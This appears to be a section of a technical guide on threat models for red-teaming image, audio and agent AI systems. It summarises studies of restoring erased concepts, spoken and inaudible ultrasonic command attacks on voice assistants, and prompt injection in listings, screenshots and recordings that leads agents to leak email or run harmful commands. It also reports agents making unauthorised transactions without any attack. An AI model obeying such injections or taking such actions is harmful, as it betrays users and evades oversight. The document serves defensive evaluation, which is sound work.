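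*M-ErasureBench* (2025) measures how often a supposedly removed concept still appears, both with ordinary prompts and with prompts optimised to bring it back. It shows how much the results depend on the threat model.

| Removal method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The three methods give fairly similar results with ordinary prompts. With adversarial prompts, the concept reappears more than four times as often under ESD as under Receler, which is trained against such prompts. ESD fails most of the time against a deliberate attacker, but a developer who only wants to stop a model from drawing nudity by accident could reasonably use it.

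Receler's 14.8% still comes from a fixed set of prompts. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that adversarial prompts a method did not meet in training can bring removed concepts back. Whether the attacker may search against the altered model itself matters most. Ring-A-Bell (2024) builds its prompts without access to that model, while P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk (both 2024) use the model's internals to find prompts that work on it. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a low success rate for Ring-A-Bell against its new removal method. That result supports a claim about a model behind an API. Anyone who downloads the model can run the stronger attacks that use its internals, so a claim about open weights needs a test with gradients. The attacker can also skip text and feed numbers directly into the generator, which a test limited to written prompts does not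 cover.

The threat model needs to state whether the attacker can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new pictures. Otherwise, a critic can retrain the model on a few pictures of the removed concept, and the developer can reply that the defence was never claimed to resist this. Computing time is a poor reason to exclude fine-tuning. In the tests of *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure*, an existing method called MACE took 680 seconds on one data-centre processor to prepare and remove ten concepts. Restoring a concept may take more or less time, but an attacker can clearly run training jobs of this length.

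A threat model for concept removal should not allow unlimited fine-tuning, because with enough pictures an attacker can teach a model a concept it never knew. A useful benchmark is the effort needed to teach the concept to a comparable model that never saw it in training. If restoring the concept takes far less effort, the removal mostly hid it. If the unaltered model is still available for download, an attacker has no reason to restore the concept, however well the removal works.

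*AEGIS* notes that making concept removal more robust to adversarial prompts usually makes other pictures worse. In the *Neighbor-Aware* tests, RECE was slightly more robust but did more damage to unrelated concepts. Evaluators should therefore report the quality of harmless pictures alongside the attack results.

### Recommended values

The figures of four pictures and ten edits below are judgements. Four matches the tests by Li and colleagues, and ten edits should be enough to split most forbidden changes into steps that look ordinary.

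| Field | Behind an API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker position | Registered user; several accounts if they are easy to open | Anyone who downloads the model |
| Goal | A picture from a fixed list of forbidden requests, including harmful writing and forbidden edits | A picture of a concept that the developer claims to have removed |
| Input limits | Any text in any language; any reference images the service accepts; no perturbation budget | Any text, image or direct numerical input; filters deleted; fine-tuning explicitly ruled in or out |
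| Knowledge | Full description of the chain; sees only pictures and refusals; may prepare attacks on open filters and generators | White-box |
| Computing power | Unlimited for preparation; report what successful attacks used | Unlimited for finding prompts; if fine-tuning is allowed, a stated number of pictures and processor hours |
| Interaction length | Results at one picture, four pictures and *k* pictures per request, with *k* from the service's caps and prices; up to ten edits, within one session and across two | Unlimited |
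| Success criterion | The user receives a picture that is harmful and shows what they asked for; the judge sees the original image and all requests, and is not one of the product's own filters | The picture recognisably shows the removed concept; report the quality of harmless pictures too |

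## Audio-language models and voice assistants

Suppose the marketplace lets buyers talk to its assistant and play it recordings. The seller of a used motorcycle posts a clip of the engine running, and a buyer asks the assistant whether the engine sounds healthy. The same assistant runs on a smart speaker in the buyer's kitchen, where it can place orders and send messages.

Three people could attack this system through sound. A buyer who wants forbidden advice can speak in any voice, upload any file, hear every reply and try again. The seller controls the engine clip but doesn't know the buyer's question and never hears the answer. A bystander, such as a visitor or an advertiser whose commercial is on television, plays sound near the speaker. That sound has to cross the room, compete with other noise and arrive at the right moment, and the bystander learns the result only if the device answers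 aloud within earshot.

### Two ways of processing speech

In a cascaded system, speech recognition software writes a transcript, a text-only model answers it, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. An end-to-end audio-language model processes the sound directly, including tone of voice and background noise. An attack on a cascaded system has to survive transcription, and a text filter can check everything the language model receives. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025), which covers six systems, therefore combines separate attack strategies for the two designs. It is worth doing the same in other evaluations.

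In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used a speech synthesiser to read five well-known text jailbreaks aloud. The attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time on end-to-end audio models, compared with 42.7% on text models. This gap doesn't show that the audio models were safer, because some of them accept only 30 seconds of sound, less than many of these jailbreaks take to read, and a synthesiser can't pronounce the strings of punctuation that other jailbreaks rely on. Plain harmful requests generally worked better spoken than typed. Testers should therefore write attacks for speech instead of converting text jailbreaks.

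### From a file to a room

An uploaded file reaches the system almost unchanged, but sound from a loudspeaker does not. If *x* is the signal the attacker plays, the microphone records roughly

$$y(t)=\sum_k r(k)\,x(t-k)+n(t)$$

where *n* is background noise and *r* is the room impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a single click would leave in that room. Echoes smear each moment of sound over later ones and can destroy a carefully tuned waveform. Attackers can compensate by tuning the sound on many simulated rooms at once, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over random image transformations.

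Chen, Song and colleagues tested this in a 10 by 4 metre room with an air conditioner, a ticking clock and traffic noise. One loudspeaker played the user's request, then a second played the attacker's sound. Without simulated rooms, the attack never worked, even with no limit on the perturbation. The table shows their results with simulated rooms, averaged over eight open models.

| Distance | Success per trial | Success in at least one of ten trials |
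|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 78% | 99% |
| 2 metres | 60% | 81% |
| 3 metres | 37% | 60% |

On one model, Qwen-Audio, 40% of the sounds worked at two metres, and each of those worked in all ten trials. Repeating a failed sound at that distance probably wouldn't have helped the attacker much, but moving closer would have.

These rates are for an attacker who had the models' parameters and only wanted the assistant to answer an innocent user with a rude refusal, which is denial of service. The sound also contained an audible spoken instruction to refuse rudely. The researchers had several ways of disguising the instruction, including birdsong and music, but did not use them in the room.

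They also tested the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, which resisted every attempt by a malicious user to get harmful content. But sounds added after an innocent user's request produced the rude refusal for 13% to 34% of requests within ten trials. The attackers' goals differ too much for these results to show which attacker is more dangerous, but resisting one clearly doesn't guarantee resisting the other.

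### Limits in place of a pixel budget

The usual limit on changes to a recording is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{recording}}}{P_{\text{change}}}$$

*P* is average power, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude. Suppose the engine clip has an average amplitude of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the seller's change has an average amplitude of 0.01. The amplitude ratio is 10, so the power ratio is 100 and the SNR is 20 dB. To reach 30 dB, the seller would have to reduce the change to about 0.003. Requiring a higher SNR therefore tightens the limit, while raising ε loosens it.

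The threat model should state which part of the recording the tester uses to compute the signal-to-noise ratio. If an attacker alters 15 seconds of an evenly loud ten-minute recording, computing the ratio over the whole file instead of the altered section raises it by 16 dB. A plainly audible change at 14 dB would then be reported as 30 dB.

SNR also doesn't account for psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in pitch and time. A change that nobody notices under a revving engine may be obvious in a pause. A masking limit sets the permitted change separately for each moment and frequency band, so it follows human hearing more closely than SNR. However, an attack designed around it may be fragile, because simple filters can remove sounds that people can't hear.

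Neither limit suits a bystander, who doesn't start from a recording. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) instead limited the amplitude of the attacker's noise to 0.01 or 0.1. With access to all of Qwen2-Audio's parameters, they made two-second noises that caused the model to output "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" in all ten runs at either amplitude. They checked only the model's text, not whether a device would carry out the command, and they acknowledge that real devices have separate wake-word detection. They also report success with sounds played through the air.

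Noise with an amplitude of 0.01 is 40 dB below the maximum a file can hold. If the loudspeaker's maximum is 90 dB at the listener's ear, the noise peaks at about 50 dB, roughly as loud as a quiet office. But the attacker can turn up the volume, so a threat model that includes a bystander should limit loudness in the room and state the distance to the microphone and the background noise level.

### When a sound has to be inaudible

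Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a television advert that might make an Amazon Echo unlock a security system or buy something. The advert has to seem innocent only if someone is listening and the device acts silently. A disguise can still help when the device replies aloud, because a listener may not know what caused the unexpected reply.

Early research took two approaches to disguising a command. "Hidden Voice Commands" (2016) described noises that devices interpreted as commands but people could not understand. In 2018, researchers altered ordinary recordings so slightly that they remained 99% similar to the originals, yet speech recognition software transcribed them as the text the attacker intended. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the device's location determines whether a nearly unchanged recording or a short burst of unintelligible noise would arouse less suspicion.

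Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, make the command inaudible by moving it to between 17 and 22 kHz, near the upper limit of human hearing. In the simplest version of this technique, the loudspeaker plays a high tone of frequency *f* whose strength follows the speech signal *m*(*t*). A microphone slightly distorts what it receives, which adds a small squared term:

$$\big[(1+m)\cos(2\pi ft)\big]^2=\tfrac12(1+2m+m^2)\big(1+\cos(4\pi ft)\big)$$

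The microphone's filter removes the part at twice the tone's frequency. The remaining signal includes *m*, so the recording contains speech that people in the room could not hear. Limiting audible loudness does not rule out this attack, so the threat model must also specify which frequencies are permitted.

An attack that hid a signal in background sound, using an ordinary loudspeaker and an iPhone, got the language model Grok-4 to answer 78% of harmful requests from one metre away and 76% from four metres. In a listening test, 32 people tried to tell whether background sound contained the hidden signal. They were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. All were aged 21 or older, so the test doesn't show whether children, who can often hear higher-pitched sounds than adults, would notice the signal.

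The Grok-4 experiment tested a cascaded system that the researchers built themselves, using a cloud service to transcribe the iPhone's recordings and passing the text to the model. A finished voice product might reject the sound earlier. The attacker's goal also doesn't suit an inaudible attack, because anyone nearby would hear a smart speaker read forbidden instructions aloud. An inaudible command that the device carries out silently would be more dangerous, so testers should use the channel for such commands.

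### Changing the voice and trying again

A user attacking a model doesn't need to hide the attack, and can repeat a request in many voices. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, using ten open models, 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Their Best-of-N attack makes 20 versions of a request and succeeds if any of them works. One variant changes the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. The other alters the signal, for example by changing its pitch or tempo or by adding noise or echo. The table gives percentages averaged over the models, with and without two defences.

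| Test | No defence | VoiceShield (input filter) | Defensive system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak wording read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Fictional or role-play framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request hidden among harmless speech | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Best of 20 voices | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Best of 20 signal changes | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

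VoiceShield stopped nearly all jailbreaks that were simply read aloud, but it made almost no difference to the search over voices. Testing only with jailbreaks read aloud would therefore have overstated how well it works. The defensive prompt worked much better against the search, but it also led to refusals of nearly half of all harmless requests.

It is less clear how much of the 45.8% comes from the voice. The plain request had one try while the voices had 20, and these models answer with some randomness, so repetition alone may explain part of the gap. Playing the unaltered request 20 times would be a useful control. The search also varied the language, which changes the words as well as the sound. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the voice has an effect, since changing the style of delivery consistently made existing attacks more successful.

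A fixed set of altered recordings is a poor substitute for this search because different requests need different changes. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), no single audio change worked on more than 4% of harmful requests to Gemini Flash or Gemini Pro, and the best hand-built combinations reached 5% and 8%.

The search over voices took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 for the fictional framing, so Feng and colleagues consider the framing the more practical threat. But 75 seconds is hardly an obstacle for a user at home. A bystander attempting the same attack would have a much bigger problem, because the twenty attempts are audible.

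### Instructions inside a recording

The most thorough study of the seller's position is *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker has the model's parameters and alters a 15-second recording without knowing what the user will ask. The attack, AudioHijack, tunes the recording on 100 sample requests so that the model begins its reply with the attacker's words and then follows them as an instruction. The researchers tested each recording on 100 new requests.

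Across 13 open models, the average attack success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the attacker's goal. Both ends of the range come from tests on the three models that can use tools. Attacks succeeded an average of 96% of the time at making these models run a web search, and 79% at the far more harmful goal of making them read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. One of the three, Voxtral-Mini, often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which helped to cut its rate to 59%. Such a confirmation step is easy to add, and a tester should record whether the product has one.

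AudioHijack disguises its changes to a recording as the natural echo of a room. The paper calls these changes imperceptible, but its experiments involved no human listeners. It reports a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 dB for speech, measured against a copy of the recording that already had echo added, so the figure leaves out part of the difference from the original. A buyer who has never heard the original engine clip would probably suspect nothing, but there is weaker evidence that the changes would escape a listener who knows how the recording should sound.

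Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent recordings that had worked on their own copies of the models to services from Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use 58% of the time on Microsoft's hosted Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and 41% on the larger Voxtral-Small. The researchers had prepared the recordings on open versions of the first two models, and the third uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini. These rates therefore apply to products built on public components and provide little evidence about voice models with private encoders.

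Warning the model about injected instructions lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most goals. A detector that examines the model's attention, meaning how much weight it gives to each part of its input, caught 93% of altered recordings. When the attacker tuned the recordings to evade it, the detector caught 69%, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. As with images, only the 69% figure fairly estimates how well the detector works against an attacker who knows the defence.

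*Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues) compared five models in four injection scenarios and found large differences between the models, so results for one open model do not reliably predict results for another.

### Turns in continuous speech

Counting turns assumes that one side finishes before the other begins. But many voice models are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak, and new sound can interrupt an answer. The threat model should therefore specify when the attacker's sound may start, how long it may last, and whether it may overlap with the user or the assistant.

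A bystander can attack effectively at the end of a user's request, because the device is already awake and listening. Chen, Song and colleagues built equipment that detects this moment and starts playing a sound about 25 milliseconds later. Half-second sounds were enough when the attacker sent them as files to Qwen-Audio. The researchers argue that users would not notice the extra delay because the total stays below the two seconds they tolerate. Their own figures (up to 1,500 milliseconds for the model, 25 for detection and 500 for the sound) add up to as much as 2,025 milliseconds, though few users would notice the difference. They also argue that a late sound would still work because the model would interrupt itself to process it. This is plausible, but their timing tests only covered delays of up to 100 milliseconds.

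The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on how often people use the device. If a household makes 20 requests a day and a compromised loudspeaker stays in the kitchen for a week, the attacker gets 140 attempts. Each failure does the attacker little harm if the family mistakes the strange noise for a fault.

For long recordings, it matters how much of the sound the attacker controls. With 15 seconds of audio altered, AudioHijack's success rate at making a small open model claim it could hear nothing fell from 97% on one-minute recordings to 58% on ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds raised the success rate to 89%. These figures can't be extrapolated to a meeting assistant that listens for an hour, because the researchers ran out of computer memory at ten minutes and a participant in a real meeting can speak more than once.

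### Where the audio evidence is thin

There is less research on audio than on images, and the gap is widest for finished products. Feng and colleagues left out commercial systems, full-duplex speech, sound played through the air and attacks over several turns. Their requests came from a text benchmark and a speech synthesiser, so the results may not hold for spontaneous speech. AudioHijack did not test phones or smart speakers. Tests through the air have used distances of one to four metres, and the room study played only 50 different user requests.

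Defences have been tested even less. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, noted a lack of defences specifically for jailbreaks through sound or video. A year later, Feng and colleagues listed several, but they tested only VoiceShield and the defensive prompt, and neither against optimised waveforms. Developers who publish safety results for a voice model should state which kind of attacker they tested against, because a model that refuses spoken requests for forbidden advice may still give that advice in response to an altered recording.

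### Values for the three attackers

The distances and noise levels below match published tests, but the ten plays, ten questions and two rooms are judgement calls. Testers should choose rooms that were not used to prepare the attack, because a sound tuned to one room may fail in another.

| Field | User | Maker of a recording | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker position | Speaks to the system or uploads audio | Third party whose recording the user plays or uploads | Third party who plays sound near the device |
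| Goal | Forbidden advice or action | Unauthorised action, false answer or refusal | Unauthorised action or denial of service |
| Input limits | Any voice, language or sound the app accepts; no SNR limit | One recording that passes for a normal one of its kind; report the SNR of the altered part; lengths from 10 seconds to the product's maximum | An ordinary-sounding or inaudible signal if someone is listening and the device acts silently; otherwise any sound; include 17–22 kHz |
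| Physical path | File if the app accepts one; otherwise a loudspeaker close to the microphone | File; also through a loudspeaker if users play recordings aloud | Loudspeaker at 1, 2 and 4 metres; background noise of 50 and 60 dB; two unfamiliar rooms |
| Knowledge | Full description of the defence; white-box access to public components, black-box access to the rest | The same, but not the user's request | The same, but not the user's request; hears replies only if the device speaks |
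| Computing power | Unlimited; report what successful attacks used | Unlimited; report what successful attacks used | Unlimited for preparation; ordinary loudspeakers |
| Interaction length | Results at 1, 10 and *k* attempts, including new voices; interruptions allowed | Practice on the attacker's own account; then one fixed recording and ten unseen questions | One sound per user request, before, during or after it; ten plays of each sound; *k* from the requests expected while the attacker is near |
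| Success criterion | The whole conversation gives real help, or the forbidden action happens | The system's records show the action, or the user receives the false answer or refusal | The device's records show the action, or the user gets no useful answer; report whether a listener noticed |

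## Autonomous agents

An autonomous agent carries out a task over many steps, choosing each action (a click, a message, a terminal command) based on what it has observed. A buyer on the marketplace might tell an agent to find a road bike for under $400 and arrange the purchase. The agent would then open dozens of listings while the buyer does something else, and everyone who wrote one of those listings would have a chance to influence it.

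The usual attacker controls only one piece of the content an agent reads. A dishonest seller, for example, controls one listing; in other products, the attacker might control one email, image or file of code. They can't change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the model. They want the agent to do something, such as make a payment, leak an address or give a favourable review.

Users may also want to misuse an agent. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, including surveillance and large-scale abuse, and the model refused 93.75% of the time. The threat model for a malicious user of a chat assistant also applies here, except that the user seeks a forbidden action instead of a forbidden answer. The rest of this section is about third parties.

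### Trusted and untrusted parts of the screen

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) divides the agent's environment into trusted and untrusted parts, and the attacker may modify only the untrusted part. On a marketplace site, for example, a dishonest seller can edit their own photo and description but not the site's buttons or another seller's listing.

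Many agents work from screenshots, which can mix trusted and untrusted content in a single image. The pixels don't record who supplied them, and a seller's photo can contain a drawing of the site's "Confirm" button. Untrusted content can also spread during a task. If the agent takes notes on a listing, the notes may contain the seller's instructions, so the evaluator should treat anything the agent derives from untrusted content as untrusted too.

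### Two hundred tasks on simulated websites

Wu and colleagues built their test on VisualWebArena, a web-agent environment with a classifieds site, a shopping site and a forum. They wrote 200 tasks in which the attacker, an ordinary user of the site, alters one piece of text or one image. Some attacks aim to mislead the agent about a detail such as a price or colour, and others to make it take an action such as adding an item to the cart or posting a comment. A script checks the final state of the site and, where necessary, the agent's answer.

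An altered image may differ from the original by at most 16/256 per colour value, and fills less than 5% of the page's pixels. The best-known result is a success rate of up to 67% against an agent based on GPT-4V. The same attack on GPT-4o succeeded 31% of the time. In both cases, the attacker had the parameters of the captioner, a separate model that describes the page's images in words for the main model. The table shows how much the GPT-4o result depends on what the attacker can alter and see.

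| What the attacker alters | What the attacker knows | Misleading captions | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the listing | No model's parameters | – | 40% |
| One image | The captioner's parameters | 92% | 31% |
| One image, which GPT-4o captions itself | Only similar public encoders | 38% | 19% |
| One image, with no captions | Only similar public encoders | – | 10% |

Plain text worked best, although Wu and colleagues had chosen its wording to work on GPT-4V. They still recommend that researchers focus on images, because image changes are harder to notice and easier to deny. This is a good argument if moderators or other shoppers inspect listings. But a buyer who has delegated the whole search may never open the listing, so an evaluator who tests only faint image changes would miss the easier attack.

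Screen size matters as well. In a separate simulation, the image attack without captions succeeded 13% of the time when a 128-pixel image appeared in a 2,048-pixel screenshot alongside text describing the original picture. It succeeded 55% of the time when a 256-pixel image appeared in a 512-pixel screenshot without such text. Phone apps may therefore be more vulnerable than desktop sites, and the test should use the product's real screen size.

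### Following an attack through the agent

To find where an attack gains or loses strength, Wu and colleagues draw the agent as a graph. Each node is a component, and each arrow *e* carries one component's output to the next. The weight of an arrow is

$$\lambda(e)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}\big[\text{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

Here *c* is an output that passes along the arrow, and *p*ₑ is the distribution of such outputs under attack. AdvIn(*c*) is the highest success rate that *c* could lead to if the attacker did not reach any later component. In the paper's tests, AdvIn(*c*) is always 0 or 1, so λ is the share of outputs that would achieve the attacker's goal if the next component followed them perfectly.

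In the worked example, the captioner produces a caption that serves the attacker in 80% of runs, so the arrow leaving the captioner has a weight of 0.8. The policy model, which chooses the agent's actions, follows such captions half the time, so the arrow leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A developer who replaces the policy model can keep the 0.8 and remeasure only the second factor.

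The measured results show a limit to this reuse, because the second factor depends on the attack as well as the model. With the captioner attack, the weight fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so GPT-4o acted on about a third of the misleading captions. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the weight fell from 0.38 to 0.19, so it acted on about half. One likely reason for the higher fraction is that an image that fools GPT-4o as a captioner also affects it when it looks at the screenshot.

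The graph is most useful for judging components that developers add to make an agent more capable. An evaluator component reviews the agent's actions and can make it try again. A value function scores several possible actions so that the agent can pick the best. The captioner attack succeeded 31% of the time against an agent with neither component.

| Added component | Attacker can't reach it | Attacker reaches it too | Attacker reaches only it |
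|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

A tester who gave the new component clean captions would conclude that it made the agent safer. In a real product, the component would probably receive the same captions as the policy model, and the agent would then be less safe than it was without the component.

Defences should be evaluated in the same way. Instructions to ignore suspicious text didn't help, and paraphrasing the text lowered the attack's success rate only to 27.5%. Asking GPT-4o to caption each image separately, and to overrule any caption that disagreed with its own, brought the rate close to zero. But an attacker can also target GPT-4o's captions, 38% of which were misleading in the earlier test. Wu and colleagues therefore estimate that a determined attacker would succeed at most 38% of the time. That limit holds only for the attack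 they used, and the newer transfer attacks described earlier fool closed models more often.

### Multiplying by exposure

Wu and colleagues started each task on the page with the altered content, because an attack can't work if the agent never sees it. They also kept only tasks that an agent had completed without an attack. Their success rates are therefore conditional on exposure. For a deployed agent,

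$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{exposure})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{exposure})$$

If the buyer's agent opens the dishonest seller's listing in 5% of searches, an attack that succeeds 31% of the time once the listing is opened succeeds in about 1.6% of all searches. In the graph, exposure is an additional factor at the start.

The attacker can influence how often the agent encounters the attack. A seller who advertises an excellent bicycle at $150 might get the agent to open the listing in half of all searches, which would raise the overall rate to 15.5%. A developer should therefore report the conditional rate first and report exposure separately, measured with an attacker who tries to increase it.

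Exposure also accumulates over long tasks. If an agent reads *n* pages, each with a probability *h* of being hostile, and obeys a hostile page with probability *p*, the chance of at least one successful attack is

$$1-(1-hp)^n$$

provided the pages are independent. With one hostile page in a thousand and *p* at 31%, an agent that reads 200 pages has a 6% chance of obeying at least one of them. This is only arithmetic, since none of the studies in this section measures how *p* changes over hours of work. An instruction may also stay in the agent's context and take effect many steps later, so the tester should let each run continue to the end of the task.

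### From screenshot to final state

An attack can change what a model writes without changing anything else. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured success at three stages. Their attacker controls one visible 700-by-500-pixel region of a web page and fills it with a picture optimised to make the agent run a harmful terminal command. The picture can differ from an ordinary starting image by up to about 32 steps per colour value. The attacker can't change the user's request, the model's parameters or the software that turns the model's text into actions, but has a copy of the target model to prepare the picture on.

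The researchers combined 15 harmful goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two kinds of web page and four harmless user tasks. They tested five open models on all 120 combinations. The first column of results shows how often the model wrote the attacker's target text, the second how often the software recognised the target action, and the third how often the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

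| Model | Target text | Recognised action | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Neither the models' text nor the final state is enough on its own to rank UI-TARS accurately. It would rank as the most vulnerable model on text alone and as the safest on final state alone. Liu and colleagues report that UI-TARS often clicked in the wrong place and drifted from its task, so it probably lacked the skill to complete the attack. A more capable version could be more dangerous without being any easier to fool, which is a good reason to report all three stages.

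The large drop between the first two stages has more than one cause. The researchers measured the first stage on stored screenshots and the other two on live pages, where rendering, cropping and compression can damage the picture. The pictures were also sensitive to position. In a separate check, one picture produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. An attacker who doesn't know the user's window size might therefore do much worse than 20.3%.

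A user may not notice a successful attack. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program the user had requested. A test that checks only whether the agent finished its task would count this run as a success for the defence. However, all four user tasks required a terminal, so the results may not apply to an agent that has no reason to open one.

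### An attacker who also edits the user's request

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a much stronger position. The attacker alters the image by up to 16 colour steps, plants an instruction in a document or web page, and adds text to the user's own command. The paper calls this attacker realistic because they have only black-box access. But access level and attacker position are separate fields in a threat model, and someone who can edit the user's command is either the user or has already broken into the user's account or device.

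The tests used two agents, one for recipes and one for poems, each run with two open models. The attacker wanted the agent to do an unrelated text task, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. On that task, with the instruction planted in a document, the average attack success rates over the four agent-model pairs were as follows.

| What the attacker changes | Success |
|---|---|
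| Document only, with a plain instruction | 49% |
| Document and user's command | 72% |
| Document and image | 71% |
| Document, image and user's command | 90% |

The 71% rate is the one to compare with work on third parties, and even that assumes one attacker controls both the document and the image. An older method that altered only the image never succeeded. Because the attacker's goal was to make the agents produce harmless text, these rates don't measure how often the agents would have sent a message or spent money.

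### Claude Opus 5 on three kinds of task

Anthropic tested Opus 5 against attackers who plant instructions in what the agent reads. The attacks came from Gray Swan's automated tool, Shade, for coding and computer use, and from professional testers for browsing. The safeguards are probes that inspect incoming content before the model acts on it and, for browsing, also a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives results with extended reasoning on.

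| Task | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
| Browsing | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Attacks on coding and computer use succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one computer-use scenario. The success rate in that one scenario was about 7.5%. The probes roughly halved the number of successes there but did not eliminate them.

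Successful browsing attacks were concentrated differently, with all of the roughly 48 successes in 11 scenarios. Each of these scenarios was attempted ten times, so attacks on them succeeded more than 40% of the time on average.

The zero in the last row is the best result in the table. If the scenarios were a random sample of what users do, it would be compatible with attacks breaking up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Anthropic doesn't report whether the testers tuned their attacks against these safeguards, which would be a harder test. The safeguards did help the older Opus 4.8, reducing the number of broken browsing scenarios from 81 to 1.

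### How permissive is Anthropic's threat model?

Anthropic describes its threat model for these tests as "deliberately permissive", because the attacker optimises against the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment, and repeated attempts may give them away. The browsing test also includes only environments where the agent is certain to see the attack. In these respects, the results should overstate the danger to an ordinary user.

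The coding test is less permissive in another respect. Shade learned its attacks on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, before Anthropic used it on the new models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5, which anyone with an account can do, might succeed more often than 0.56% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' results on adaptive attacks suggest that the difference could be large. Anthropic also doesn't name the models Shade trained against. If they included Opus 4.8, whose rate in this test was 7.03%, part of Opus 5's improvement over it comes from how the test was set up.

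The 0.56% is therefore a fair estimate for an attacker who knows the task very well but has never tried the model. That combination is unusual, and the real rate could be higher or lower. Anthropic states that Shade optimised directly against the computer-use test cases, so that result is better evidence of robustness, though it covers only 14 scenarios.

### OpenAI's rates per query

OpenAI averages its results over queries to the defending model. On its internal test of indirect prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks on 96.23% of queries and GPT-6 Astra on 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction.

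The attacker in this test is GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack model. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to it, and continued this approach with Astra. The 0.21% may therefore partly reflect familiarity with one attacker. Two comparisons with the Gray Swan benchmark point the same way:

- Astra's 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts there implies an average of at least 0.59% per attempt, nearly three times the internal figure, if a query and an attempt are roughly the same thing.
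- The two tests rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rates as 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On Gray Swan's attacks, Anthropic measured 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts.

A developer who chose Luna for its low rate on the first test would have picked the weakest of the three on the second.

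Agents also take harmful actions when nobody attacks them. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and measured unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases for Astra and 38.0% for Sol. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced these rates to 4.3% and 7.4%. A tester who counts every unauthorised transaction as a successful attack may be including ordinary mistakes, so each scenario also needs a run without the attack. The threat model should also state whether the agent asks for confirmation and how the simulated user replies.

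These results will soon be out of date, since both companies have released newer models. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that release, adds that resistance to indirect injection has improved. The earlier Mythos 5 resisted poorly in at least one setting, browsing without safeguards, where 29.7% of attack attempts succeeded.

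### Injections that persist in memory

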